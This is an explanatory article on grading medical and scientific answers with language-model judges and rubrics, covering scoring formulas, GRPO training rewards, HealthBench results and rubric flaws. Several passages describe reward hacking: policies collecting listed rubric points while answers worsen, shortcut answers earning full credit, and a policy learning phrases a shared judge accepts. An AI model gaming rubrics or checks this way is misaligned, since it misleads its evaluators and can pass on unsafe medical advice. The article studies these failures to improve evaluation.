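# Grading medical and scientific answers by rubric with language-model judges, and how reliable many judged criteria are together

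## What does it mean to grade an answer by rubric with a language model as judge?

Rubric grading scores free-text answers that have no single correct wording. Someone writes a list, called a rubric, of statements that a good answer to a particular question should satisfy, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance", and gives each statement a number of points. A grader decides which statements hold, and a formula turns those decisions into a score. In AI research, the answers come from language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the grader is now often another language model, called a judge. Researchers use the scores to test models on medical and scientific questions. Since 2025 they have also used them to train models, so a judge's mistakes can affect how the model it grades behaves.

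### What a final answer leaves out

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam without any judgement, which helps explain why tests of medical language models have relied so much on exams. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on these models in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* and found that 60% used public test sets drawn from medical exams.

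A multiple-choice exam mark records only which option the model picked. The model may have reasoned through the case, recognised the likely option, or remembered the question, since these exams are widely available online. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on the same 2,576 questions with and without answer choices, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the choices were removed. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller fall, from 76.9% to 57.0%, across seven models and 1,035 diagnostic cases. Some of the fall may come from the questions themselves, because a question written for four options can have several defensible answers without them. Even so, answering without options is closer to clinical practice, where patients don't come with a list of answers to choose from.

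Without answer options, a computer can no longer mark answers by matching letters, so both teams needed a language model to decide whether a free-text answer meant the same thing as the official one. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, an expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked. In Fang and colleagues' study, two physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the judge had accepted, so the true accuracy without options may be lower than 57.0%.

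Alaa and colleagues compared models' results on exam questions with their results on hospital records. For each question in MedQA, a collection from the US medical licensing exam, they found ten patients whose notes named the drug or diagnosis that was the right answer. GPT-4 was right on 71% of the exam questions and 28% of the patients. On patients matched to questions it had answered correctly, it was right 29% of the time, so a correct exam answer barely predicted success on the matching patients. These models are long out of date, GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the hospital notes, and matching patients by a drug or a diagnosis is crude. But the experiment's question, whether a test measures what people think it measures, is still relevant. Psychologists call this construct validity.

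A correct final diagnosis is weak evidence of good clinical reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews a study that tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing other possible diagnoses early on, and they settled on one explanation too soon. Grading only the final diagnosis misses this weakness, which matters because the early list shapes which tests a doctor orders for a real patient.

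Exact answer checks in science, which compare a number or formula with the official one, have the same problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, got roughly 200,162, and tried the odd numbers nearby until six primes fitted. It earned full marks with hardly any number theory. On hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, Ren and colleagues estimate that invalid shortcuts produced 8.2% of credited answers for the best of eleven models and 44.1% for the worst. These figures are probably too low, because their detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed. People could disagree about whether the prime search deserves a zero, but a check on the final number can't distinguish it from a derivation.

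Exact checks also restrict which questions a test can include. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore has two kinds of science question. Its olympiad problems have a number, an expression or a short phrase as their answer. Its research problems are open-ended, and each comes with a 10-point rubric that also gives marks for intermediate steps.

### Criteria, weights and verdicts

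The quickest way to grade an open answer is to ask a judge for one overall mark, say from 1 to 10, which researchers call a Likert rating. The judge applies its own unstated criteria and weights, so a 6 doesn't show whether the answer missed a drug interaction or was clumsily written.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a rubric as a list of criteria, each paired with a weight. A criterion is a statement that an answer either meets (1) or doesn't meet (0), and its weight is the number of points it carries. Under this definition, an exact answer check is a rubric with one criterion. A verdict is the judge's decision on one criterion for one answer. The usual notation has the same symbol for the criterion's true value and the judge's verdict, which makes it easy to forget that they can differ.

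Combining the separate verdicts by a formula is explicit aggregation; showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating is implicit aggregation.

Judges also need rules for applying a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judges to count a criterion with several parts as met only if every part holds, except that one example is enough when the criterion lists examples after "such as". A criterion is met when its statement is true of the answer, even if the statement describes a fault, so "is overly verbose" is met when the answer is too long.

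Weights matter because models tend to meet the minor criteria more often than the critical ones. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three leading models on five clinical scenarios with 184 criteria in total. The models met 80–90% of the criteria with the lowest weight and only 32–42% of those that clinicians had marked as critical. The sample is very small, and the team chose the scenarios to be hard, but an unweighted count would have let the easy criteria make up for the critical ones.

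### One answer, two scores

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour and asks what to do. The model replies that this could be a heart attack, that he should call an ambulance now, and that he should drive himself to hospital if the ambulance is slow.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | met |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +5 | met |
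| Tells him to sit down and rest while he waits | +5 | not met |
| Tells him to have a list of his medicines ready | +4 | not met |
| Suggests that he drive himself to hospital | −8 | met |

One way to score this is to add up the points for everything met and divide by the largest total that the positive criteria allow:

(10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 5 + 5 + 4) = 7/24 = 0.29

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses a language model to grade answers by rubric. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the procedure in pseudocode; the last step raises any negative result to zero.

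Mahmoud and colleagues use another formula for their training reward. An answer earns the points of each harmful criterion that it avoids, and the denominator is the sum of all weights with their minus signs removed. The man's answer did not avoid the harm, so it earns nothing there:

(10 + 5 + 0) / (10 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 8) = 15/32 = 0.47

The two formulas give scores 0.18 apart from identical verdicts. They also penalize the harmful advice differently. Telling him to drive lowers the score by a third of the scale under the first formula and by a quarter under the second. A blank answer, which contains no harmful advice, scores 0 under the first and 0.25 under the second.

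*PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for legal and financial questions, notes that even the wording of a criterion can change the score. Suppose the last line of the table read "does not suggest that he drive himself", worth plus 8. The same answer fails this criterion, which tests the same medical point, but the positive maximum rises to 32, and the first formula now gives 0.47 as well.

Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same untrained model on HealthBench both ways and got 0.212 and 0.474. Other teams don't use yes-or-no verdicts. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), for example, gives half credit for partly meeting some criteria and takes off half a criterion's points for an error. Comparing rubric scores from two papers therefore means little until the reader has checked both formulas.

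The choice of formula matters less within a single question. In the example, the second score is always (24 × the first score + 8) / 32, so the two formulas rank any set of answers in the same order unless the cut-off at zero creates ties. Across many questions with different amounts of harm in their rubrics, the averages could in principle rank two models differently.

### From a score to a training signal

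In training, the score is used as a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, answers the same question several times with some randomness, and each attempt is called a rollout. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per question, while Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) sample 32 in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. The judge scores every rollout against the same rubric, and training then makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

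Both teams use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Say four rollouts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the first rollout less likely and the last more likely, and the two middle rollouts have no effect. (Bhattarai and colleagues compare each rollout with the average of the others, which makes the differences from the average a third larger in a group of four but keeps their order.) The same advantage applies to every word of a rollout, so it doesn't show which criterion made the difference.

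The model learns only from differences in reward within the group. If all four rollouts earn 0.9, or all four earn 0.1, every advantage is zero. This is much of the case for using rubrics as rewards. On a hard question, an exact answer check may give all four rollouts zero, which provides no signal, while a rubric can still score a partly correct answer above one that is entirely wrong. Bhattarai and colleagues call this partial credit.

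The choice between 0.29 and 0.47 therefore hardly matters for GRPO. For any one question, the second formula only stretches and shifts the scores from the first, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The advantages are the same unless the cut-off at zero changes a score.

If the judge scores all four rollouts 0.2 too high, the advantages don't change. But if it scores only one of the middle answers 0.2 too high, the rewards become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the advantages become −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. Training then reinforces the overrated answer as strongly as the best one and moves the policy away from the other middle answer, even though the two middle answers are equally good.

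### Three ways a score can mislead

A judge may make one kind of error more often than the other. A false positive is a criterion that the judge marks as met when it isn't, and a false negative is one that it marks as unmet when it is met. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on medical answers. One small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, disagreed with the majority on 38.1% of verdicts, and nearly all of those were false positives (37.1% of verdicts, against 1.0% false negatives). GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the majority less often, and its errors were more balanced, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. False positives usually raise a score, but they lower it when the criterion carries negative points.

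The rate of agreement with doctors can make a lenient judge look good. If doctors find that 80 of 100 criteria are met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time, even though its verdicts don't depend on the answers. Many papers therefore report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". The F1 score for each class is twice the number of correct verdicts in that class, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false positives and the false negatives. The lenient judge scores 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

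A judge may also give a different verdict when it is given the same answer again. If the verdict on the ambulance flips in the example, the net total drops to −3 and the HealthBench score goes from 0.29 to 0. Repeated judging tends to average out random flips like this, but not bias or, as Bhattarai and colleagues note, errors that several criteria share. Because a judge can repeatedly give the same wrong verdict, testing its consistency can't replace comparing its verdicts with those of doctors.

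Even when the verdicts are correct, the rubric may leave out something important. Suppose another model meets all four positive criteria, says nothing about driving, and adds that chest pain which fades within ten minutes never needs a doctor. That advice could kill someone, but no criterion covers it, so even a panel of cardiologists applying the rubric perfectly would have to give the answer 24 out of 24. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare answers both with and without the rubric. The gaps are more dangerous in training, because a policy can learn to collect the listed points while the rest of the answer gets worse, a form of reward hacking.

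## Which medical and scientific tests use rubrics, and how are the rubrics written?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the usual point of comparison for medical tests graded by rubric. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model has to write the next reply in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. Some of the conversations came from language models and some from people who were trying to make models fail. The users in them include patients and clinicians. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so a HealthBench score doesn't estimate how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use.

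The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in total, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, the median conversation has 11 criteria and the judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

The conversations fall into seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in an open-source collection from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the size of each:

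| Theme | What it tests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Adapting advice to local resources | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Handling ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence | 1,071 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Writing for the user's level of knowledge | 919 |
| Context seeking | Noticing and asking for missing information | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Recognising emergencies | 482 |
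| Health data tasks | Clinical notes and other structured work | 477 |
| Response depth | Giving the right amount of detail | 360 |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). These are shares of criteria, not points, but they suggest that covering more material raises an answer's score more than being easy to read does.

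In the original study, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13 on average. When physicians could start from answers by OpenAI's April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. The low score without AI may partly reflect short answers, so it isn't good evidence that the physicians lacked knowledge. A three-sentence reply can't meet eleven criteria, even if it is what the patient needs.

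HealthBench has two commonly used subsets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 of the most difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria for critical behaviours, on which physicians strongly agreed.

### HealthBench Professional and the current scores

HealthBench Professional is a newer OpenAI test of questions that clinicians ask in their work. It has 525 cases, each with its own rubric written by physicians (*InclusionMed*, 2026). About a third of the cases come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership).

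OpenAI gives scores on all four versions in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the test report that accompanied the model. The figures below include a correction of 22 September 2026. The main figure is adjusted for answer length, and the raw score follows in brackets.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 57.7 (62.4) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
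| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (58.7) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 32.7 (34.3) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.1 (95.2) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

OpenAI adjusts for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score. On HealthBench Professional, every further 500 characters cost 1.47 points, and shorter answers gain at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score becomes:

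68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7

On the original HealthBench, the penalty is twice as large, at 2.99 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra have higher raw scores there than GPT-6 Astra, which leads only after the penalty is applied.

The original test no longer separates the strongest models well. In 2025 OpenAI reported a raw score of 59.8 for its o3 model, higher than any in the HealthBench row above. The judge may have changed since then, which would make the comparison unreliable. Inspect Evals ran o3 on 250 of the test's conversations with a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, and got 50.5.

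OpenAI now thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", a level beyond which differences between models are mostly noise, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. In its internal testing, gains on the newer test predicted gains on other health tests much better. The ceiling is near 58 out of 100, perhaps because many of the remaining 42 points depend on judging errors or on criteria that a second physician wouldn't have asked for. The scores of about 95 on Consensus fit that explanation, although the consensus criteria may just be easier.

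OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores for other companies' models: 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the judge. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5. OpenAI's run may be fair, but a run by someone else would be better evidence because OpenAI also designed the test.

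Small gaps between scores in these lists mean little. Inspect Evals found a standard error of about 2 points on 250 HealthBench conversations. If scores on HealthBench Professional vary as much from case to case, its 525 cases would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, far more than the 0.4-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Physicians did much better on this test than on the original. They scored 43.7 with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That was about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.8, and 15 points below GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians.

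### Other ways to build a medical rubric

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians chose its criteria and weights without giving reasons, and because nothing connects a criterion to the strength of the medical evidence behind it. The GAPS system generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, using GRADE, a standard scheme for rating medical evidence, so anyone can trace a criterion back to its source. But much of HealthBench concerns decisions that guidelines rarely settle, such as whether to ask another question before giving advice, and it's hard to see how this method could replace physicians there.

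ClinConsensus also uses physicians but fixes the number of criteria at 30 for each of its 2,500 cases, or 75,000 in total. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 gets no credit. This threshold stops a model from earning a respectable average with many answers that each meet only a few criteria, but it also scores an answer that meets nine criteria the same as one that meets none.

In PhysicianBench, one of the tests InclusionMed includes, the model works inside electronic health records. The test has 100 cases from 21 specialties, with 670 checkpoints in total. Ordinary software checks whether the record ends up in the right state, and rubrics cover the reasoning and documentation. This division seems sensible because a program can tell whether an order is in the record without any judgement.

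### Rubrics in science

Scientists with doctorates in physics, chemistry and biology wrote the research problems in FrontierScience, a test by Wang and colleagues, along with their 10-point rubrics. The main set has 60 research problems. GPT-5 is the judge, and an answer counts as correct if it earns at least 7 points. This cut-off makes results easy to report but discards part of what the rubric measures, because it ignores the difference between 0 and 6.5 points and between 7 and 10.

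Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used far longer rubrics in *PaperBench*, which tests whether a model can reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. It covers 20 papers and has 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper. The researchers wrote each rubric with an author of the paper, who knows which details the result depends on. The judge is OpenAI's o3-mini.

PaperBench arranges these requirements in a tree, because a flat list would give most of the score to whichever part of the work was split into the most requirements. The judge grades only the requirements at the ends of the branches, and each one higher up gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a rubric has two branches of equal weight, one with eight requirements about the code, all met, and the other with two about the results, both unmet. A flat count gives 8/10 = 0.8. The tree gives (1 + 0)/2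 = 0.5, which is a fairer score for a submission that runs but doesn't reproduce the finding.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers doctoral-level physics and chemistry, as well as finance and consulting. Professionals in those fields wrote about 30 criteria for each of 80 tasks and decided by hand which criteria a set of model answers met. The team compared possible judges with the experts on more than 7,000 of these decisions and chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model that is cheap to run.

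Experts' time limits the size of all three tests. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids that limit by using language models to draw both questions and criteria from published survey articles, which produced about 21,000 questions and 160,000 criteria in 75 fields. A language model also judges the answers. When 31 annotators with doctoral training checked a sample, they thought 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in a good answer. The criteria still draw on experts' knowledge through the survey articles, but an answer gets no credit for a good point that the survey left out or that researchers discovered later.

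### How to write a criterion

In the Inspect Evals version of HealthBench, each call to the judge contains the conversation and a single criterion, so each criterion has to make sense alone. "Also gives the dose" is useless because the judge can't see which drug the previous criterion was about. "Gives the correct dose of aspirin" is better, but the judge still has to know the dose. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting the correct answer in the criterion, so that the judge only has to compare the response with it instead of recalling the answer.

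Their advice comes from writing rubrics for complicated instructions and office work, with 10 to 40 criteria per task, but most of it carries over to medicine. The standard rule is that a criterion should be atomic, meaning it tests one thing. Mehta and colleagues argue that writers can split criteria too finely and should stop at the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which they call "maximum viable atomicity".

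Take an invented criterion: "tells the patient to stop metformin because his kidney function is too low". Someone who follows the standard rule to the letter might split it into three:

- mentions metformin
- comments on kidney function
- recommends stopping a drug

An answer that tells the patient to keep taking metformin because his kidneys are fine, and to stop his statin, meets all three criteria but gives dangerous advice. In training, such a rubric would reward answers that contain the expected words even when the medical advice is wrong.

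A criterion can also follow the wording of a question too closely. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish but fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish. A rubric writer who looks only at the request might reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. The paper's rubric writers first read several model answers, then restate the user's aim in their own words and write criteria for that aim.

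The rubric writers also test each criterion on the judge before using it. The writer grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. Then the writer edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required poems to avoid alliteration, and it failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. It worked once the writer defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

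The edit is useful because it exposes a criterion that the judge would mark as met whatever the answer. But it tests the criterion on only a couple of answers, and a model in training will produce thousands that the rubric's writer did not anticipate.

### Yes-or-no questions instead of scales

Google researchers tested whether yes-or-no criteria are more reliable than ratings on a scale. They took Likert questions about answers on diabetes, heart disease and obesity and split them into many small yes-or-no questions (Metwally and McDuff, 2025, *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*).

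Raters agreed with each other significantly more when they used the yes-or-no questions. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is high when most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters.

Raters took too long to answer the full list of questions, so the team used Google's Gemini model to remove those that didn't apply to a given answer. Raters then took about half as long as they did with the Likert questions, and their agreement stayed as high as with the full list.

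Gemini's judgments of whether a question was relevant matched the majority view of three medical experts only 77% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.83. Metwally and McDuff conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough, because agreement between raters didn't fall. But agreement can't show whether the filter wrongly removed relevant questions, because the raters never see those questions and so can't disagree about them.

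The team also checked whether the scores respond to real differences in quality. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, a model answered health questions twice, once with the person's full data and once without the important biomarkers. An automated judge using the yes-or-no questions consistently scored the first answer much higher. With the Likert questions, the gap was smaller and inconsistent. If many of the yes-or-no questions ask whether the answer uses a particular biomarker, part of the gap follows from how the questions were written. The result is still useful because a judge in this field needs to distinguish advice based on someone's blood tests from generic advice.

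### Finding flaws in a rubric

Most research judges a rubric by its results, such as how well judges agree when they use it. That can't expose a rubric that is clear and consistent but measures the wrong thing. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, instead examine the text and weights of the rubric directly. They list nine kinds of flaw, which the table illustrates with invented examples for the man with chest pain:

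| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the danger well" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives the correct dose of aspirin", with no dose stated |
| Several criteria merged | "Tells him to call an ambulance, rest and unlock the door" |
| Missing criteria | No line about driving himself to hospital |
| Misalignment | "Describes the history of heart surgery" |
| Rigidity | "Uses the term myocardial infarction" |
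| Redundancy | "Says to call an ambulance" and "says to phone for an ambulance" |
| Hackability | "Mentions safety" |
| Miscalibrated weights | 10 points for the list of medicines, 4 for the ambulance |

To detect these flaws, Aich and colleagues borrow measures from educational testing. One is the content validity ratio, which dates from 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and if n of them say yes:

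ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6, and zero votes give −1. Other measures cover how relevant the criteria are to the task, how evenly they cover its aims and how much they repeat each other. There are 17 measures, not counting separate ones for the weights. GPT-5.5 simulates the panel by inventing five specialists for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic, and voting as each of them.

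The team then took 60 good rubrics that human experts had written for professional and command-line tasks, and had a Claude model introduce one flaw at a time. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in the 17 measures to identify which of eight flaws a rubric had. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the flaw directly, was right 56.7% of the time. It missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

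The comparison favors the classifier because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude saw one rubric at a time. Someone checking a new rubric has no original to compare it with, as Aich and colleagues acknowledge, and would need typical values from many other rubrics. This matters most for missing criteria, because deletions in the experiment showed up mainly as fewer criteria, and nobody knows in advance how many a new rubric should have.

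Some of the measures can also give badly written criteria higher scores. When the team merged several criteria into one, average relevance went up, because a merged criterion touches more of the task. Choosing between rubrics by that average would therefore favor long compound criteria that are hard to judge.

The weights need a separate check, because every criterion can be sound while the points go to the wrong ones. Aich and colleagues calculate how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. In the chest-pain rubric, the absolute values of the points add up to 32. If the panel considers it essential to name a heart attack, which is worth 5 points, an answer that doesn't name it keeps 27/32, or 84%. In the human-written rubrics, an answer that fails the essential criterion whose failure loses the fewest points keeps 95% of the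 score on average. Longer rubrics raise this figure because each criterion has a smaller share of the points.

In 10 of the 48 rubrics that the team could rank, the criteria that the panel rated less essential tended to carry more points. The paper presents this as a fault in the rubrics. But human experts set the weights, and the panel's votes came from GPT-5.5, so the experts may have been right in some of the ten cases.

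## How is a rubric turned into a training reward, and does the training work?

HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write rubrics for 5,000 conversations. A training set is often several times larger, so most teams let a language model write the rubrics. In the best-known example, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. They built two datasets of questions with rubrics, RaR-Medicine (20,166 questions) and RaR-Science (20,625).

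### How a model writes the rubrics

The questions come from public collections that already include a reference answer for each one. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o reads the question and the reference answer, then writes a list of criteria and gives each one a label. The label sets the weight:

| Label | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | A critical fact or safety check; without it the answer is invalid | 1.0 |
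| Important | Key reasoning or completeness | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A common mistake or omission | 0.9 |

The first version of the paper used 0.8 for pitfalls. The writing model was instructed to produce 7 to 20 criteria, depending on how complex the question is. It averaged 7.5, so it usually stopped close to the minimum.

The reference answer is supposed to bring expert knowledge into the rubric, but some reference answers contain very little. One published example asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (not a word, but probably meant to be "emulsifiers") would change this. The reference answer is a single sentence, "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them must come from the question and from what the model that wrote the rubric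 already knew. One criterion, labelled Important, requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work, so an answer that treats the word as real scores higher than one that points out the mistake.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Explicit aggregation combines the separate verdicts by a formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

Pitfalls need no minus sign here, because Gunjal and colleagues phrase them so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

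For example, in one RaR-Medicine question, a model must decide how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the deficit too fast is risky. Suppose one model correctly calculates the 780 mEq but recommends giving all of it within four hours, and another writes only "about 150 mEq, a partial correction, because correcting too fast is dangerous". The table shortens the real criteria, and the answers and verdicts are invented.

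| Criterion | Weight | Gives 780 mEq | Gives 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula for the deficit | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | not met |
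| Interprets the deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met |

The weights add up to 5.3. The overdose earns 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 and the safe answer earns 2.6/5.3 = 0.49, so the safe answer ranks higher by only 0.11. If the judge accepts the arithmetic without the lower dose on the fourth criterion, the overdose rises to 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 and GRPO reinforces it more strongly than the safe answer. The writing model's instructions describe an answer that lacks an essential point as invalid, but the weighted sum deducts only 19% for it here.

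With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. For 16 rollouts and 7.5 criteria, this takes 16 ratings per question, compared with 120 verdicts for explicit aggregation. The reward is coarser, because ten possible ratings can't fully rank 16 rollouts, and the rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other. But a judge that reads the whole rubric can in principle give the answer with the overdose a 1.

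In the first version of the paper, implicit aggregation worked better than explicit aggregation. On a HealthBench subset of 1,000 conversations, it scored 31.9% compared with 29.8% when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and 31.1% compared with 25.6% when o3-mini wrote them. Gunjal and colleagues think the judge balances each question's criteria better than fixed weights do.

The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. In the published medical example, the pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks", which is true of a bad answer. In the boric acid example, the pitfall is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which is true of a good answer. A formula that gives credit whenever the statement is true would reward the bad answer in the first example, whereas a judge rating the whole answer can infer what the writer meant. Other teams have since tried more complex formulas for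 combining verdicts.

### How much the rewards helped

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored 16 sampled answers per question, and GRPO updated the policy for 300 steps. The main baseline used the same training, except that GPT-4o-mini rated each answer directly from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that training on rubrics beat training on direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains. The first version of the paper reports a 28% gain on HealthBench, from 24.9% of the available points with direct ratings to 31.9% with rubrics. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 23.6%, so training on direct ratings hardly improved on a publicly available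 model.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy on HealthBench conversations outside the test subset, which let them compare model-written rubrics with the physicians' own. They also varied whether a reference answer was available. When there was one, the judge saw it in the rating condition, and the model that wrote the rubrics saw it in the rubric condition.

| Reward | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
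|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Adding a rubric alone gains 8.1 points and adding a reference answer alone gains 7.8, but adding both gains only 12.0, less than the combined 15.9. The benefits seem to overlap, perhaps because both give the judge information about what a good answer to the particular question contains. A team that already uses good reference answers should therefore expect to gain only about four more points by adding rubrics based on them.

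The physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, about one point less than the model-written rubrics with references. That difference could easily be noise, because what looks like the same set-up scores 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. Clinicians had also approved the reference answers, so the model-written rubrics contain physicians' knowledge too. The result therefore isn't evidence that models write better rubrics than physicians do. Training the policy to imitate expert answers directly gave only 20.4%.

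Two other results suggest that the details of the rubric matter less than one might expect. Rubrics that six models wrote without reference answers led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and those from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model (31.9%) did slightly better than those from its 32-billion-parameter model (31.1%). Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, did much worse in the first version, at 29.0% against 37.2% for the full rubrics. The policy evidently benefits from criteria specific to the question, even when their weights are rough.

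### One judge for training and testing

GPT-4o-mini assigned the rewards during training and also graded the HealthBench answers afterwards. A policy that had only learned which phrases GPT-4o-mini accepts would therefore score higher on HealthBench too.

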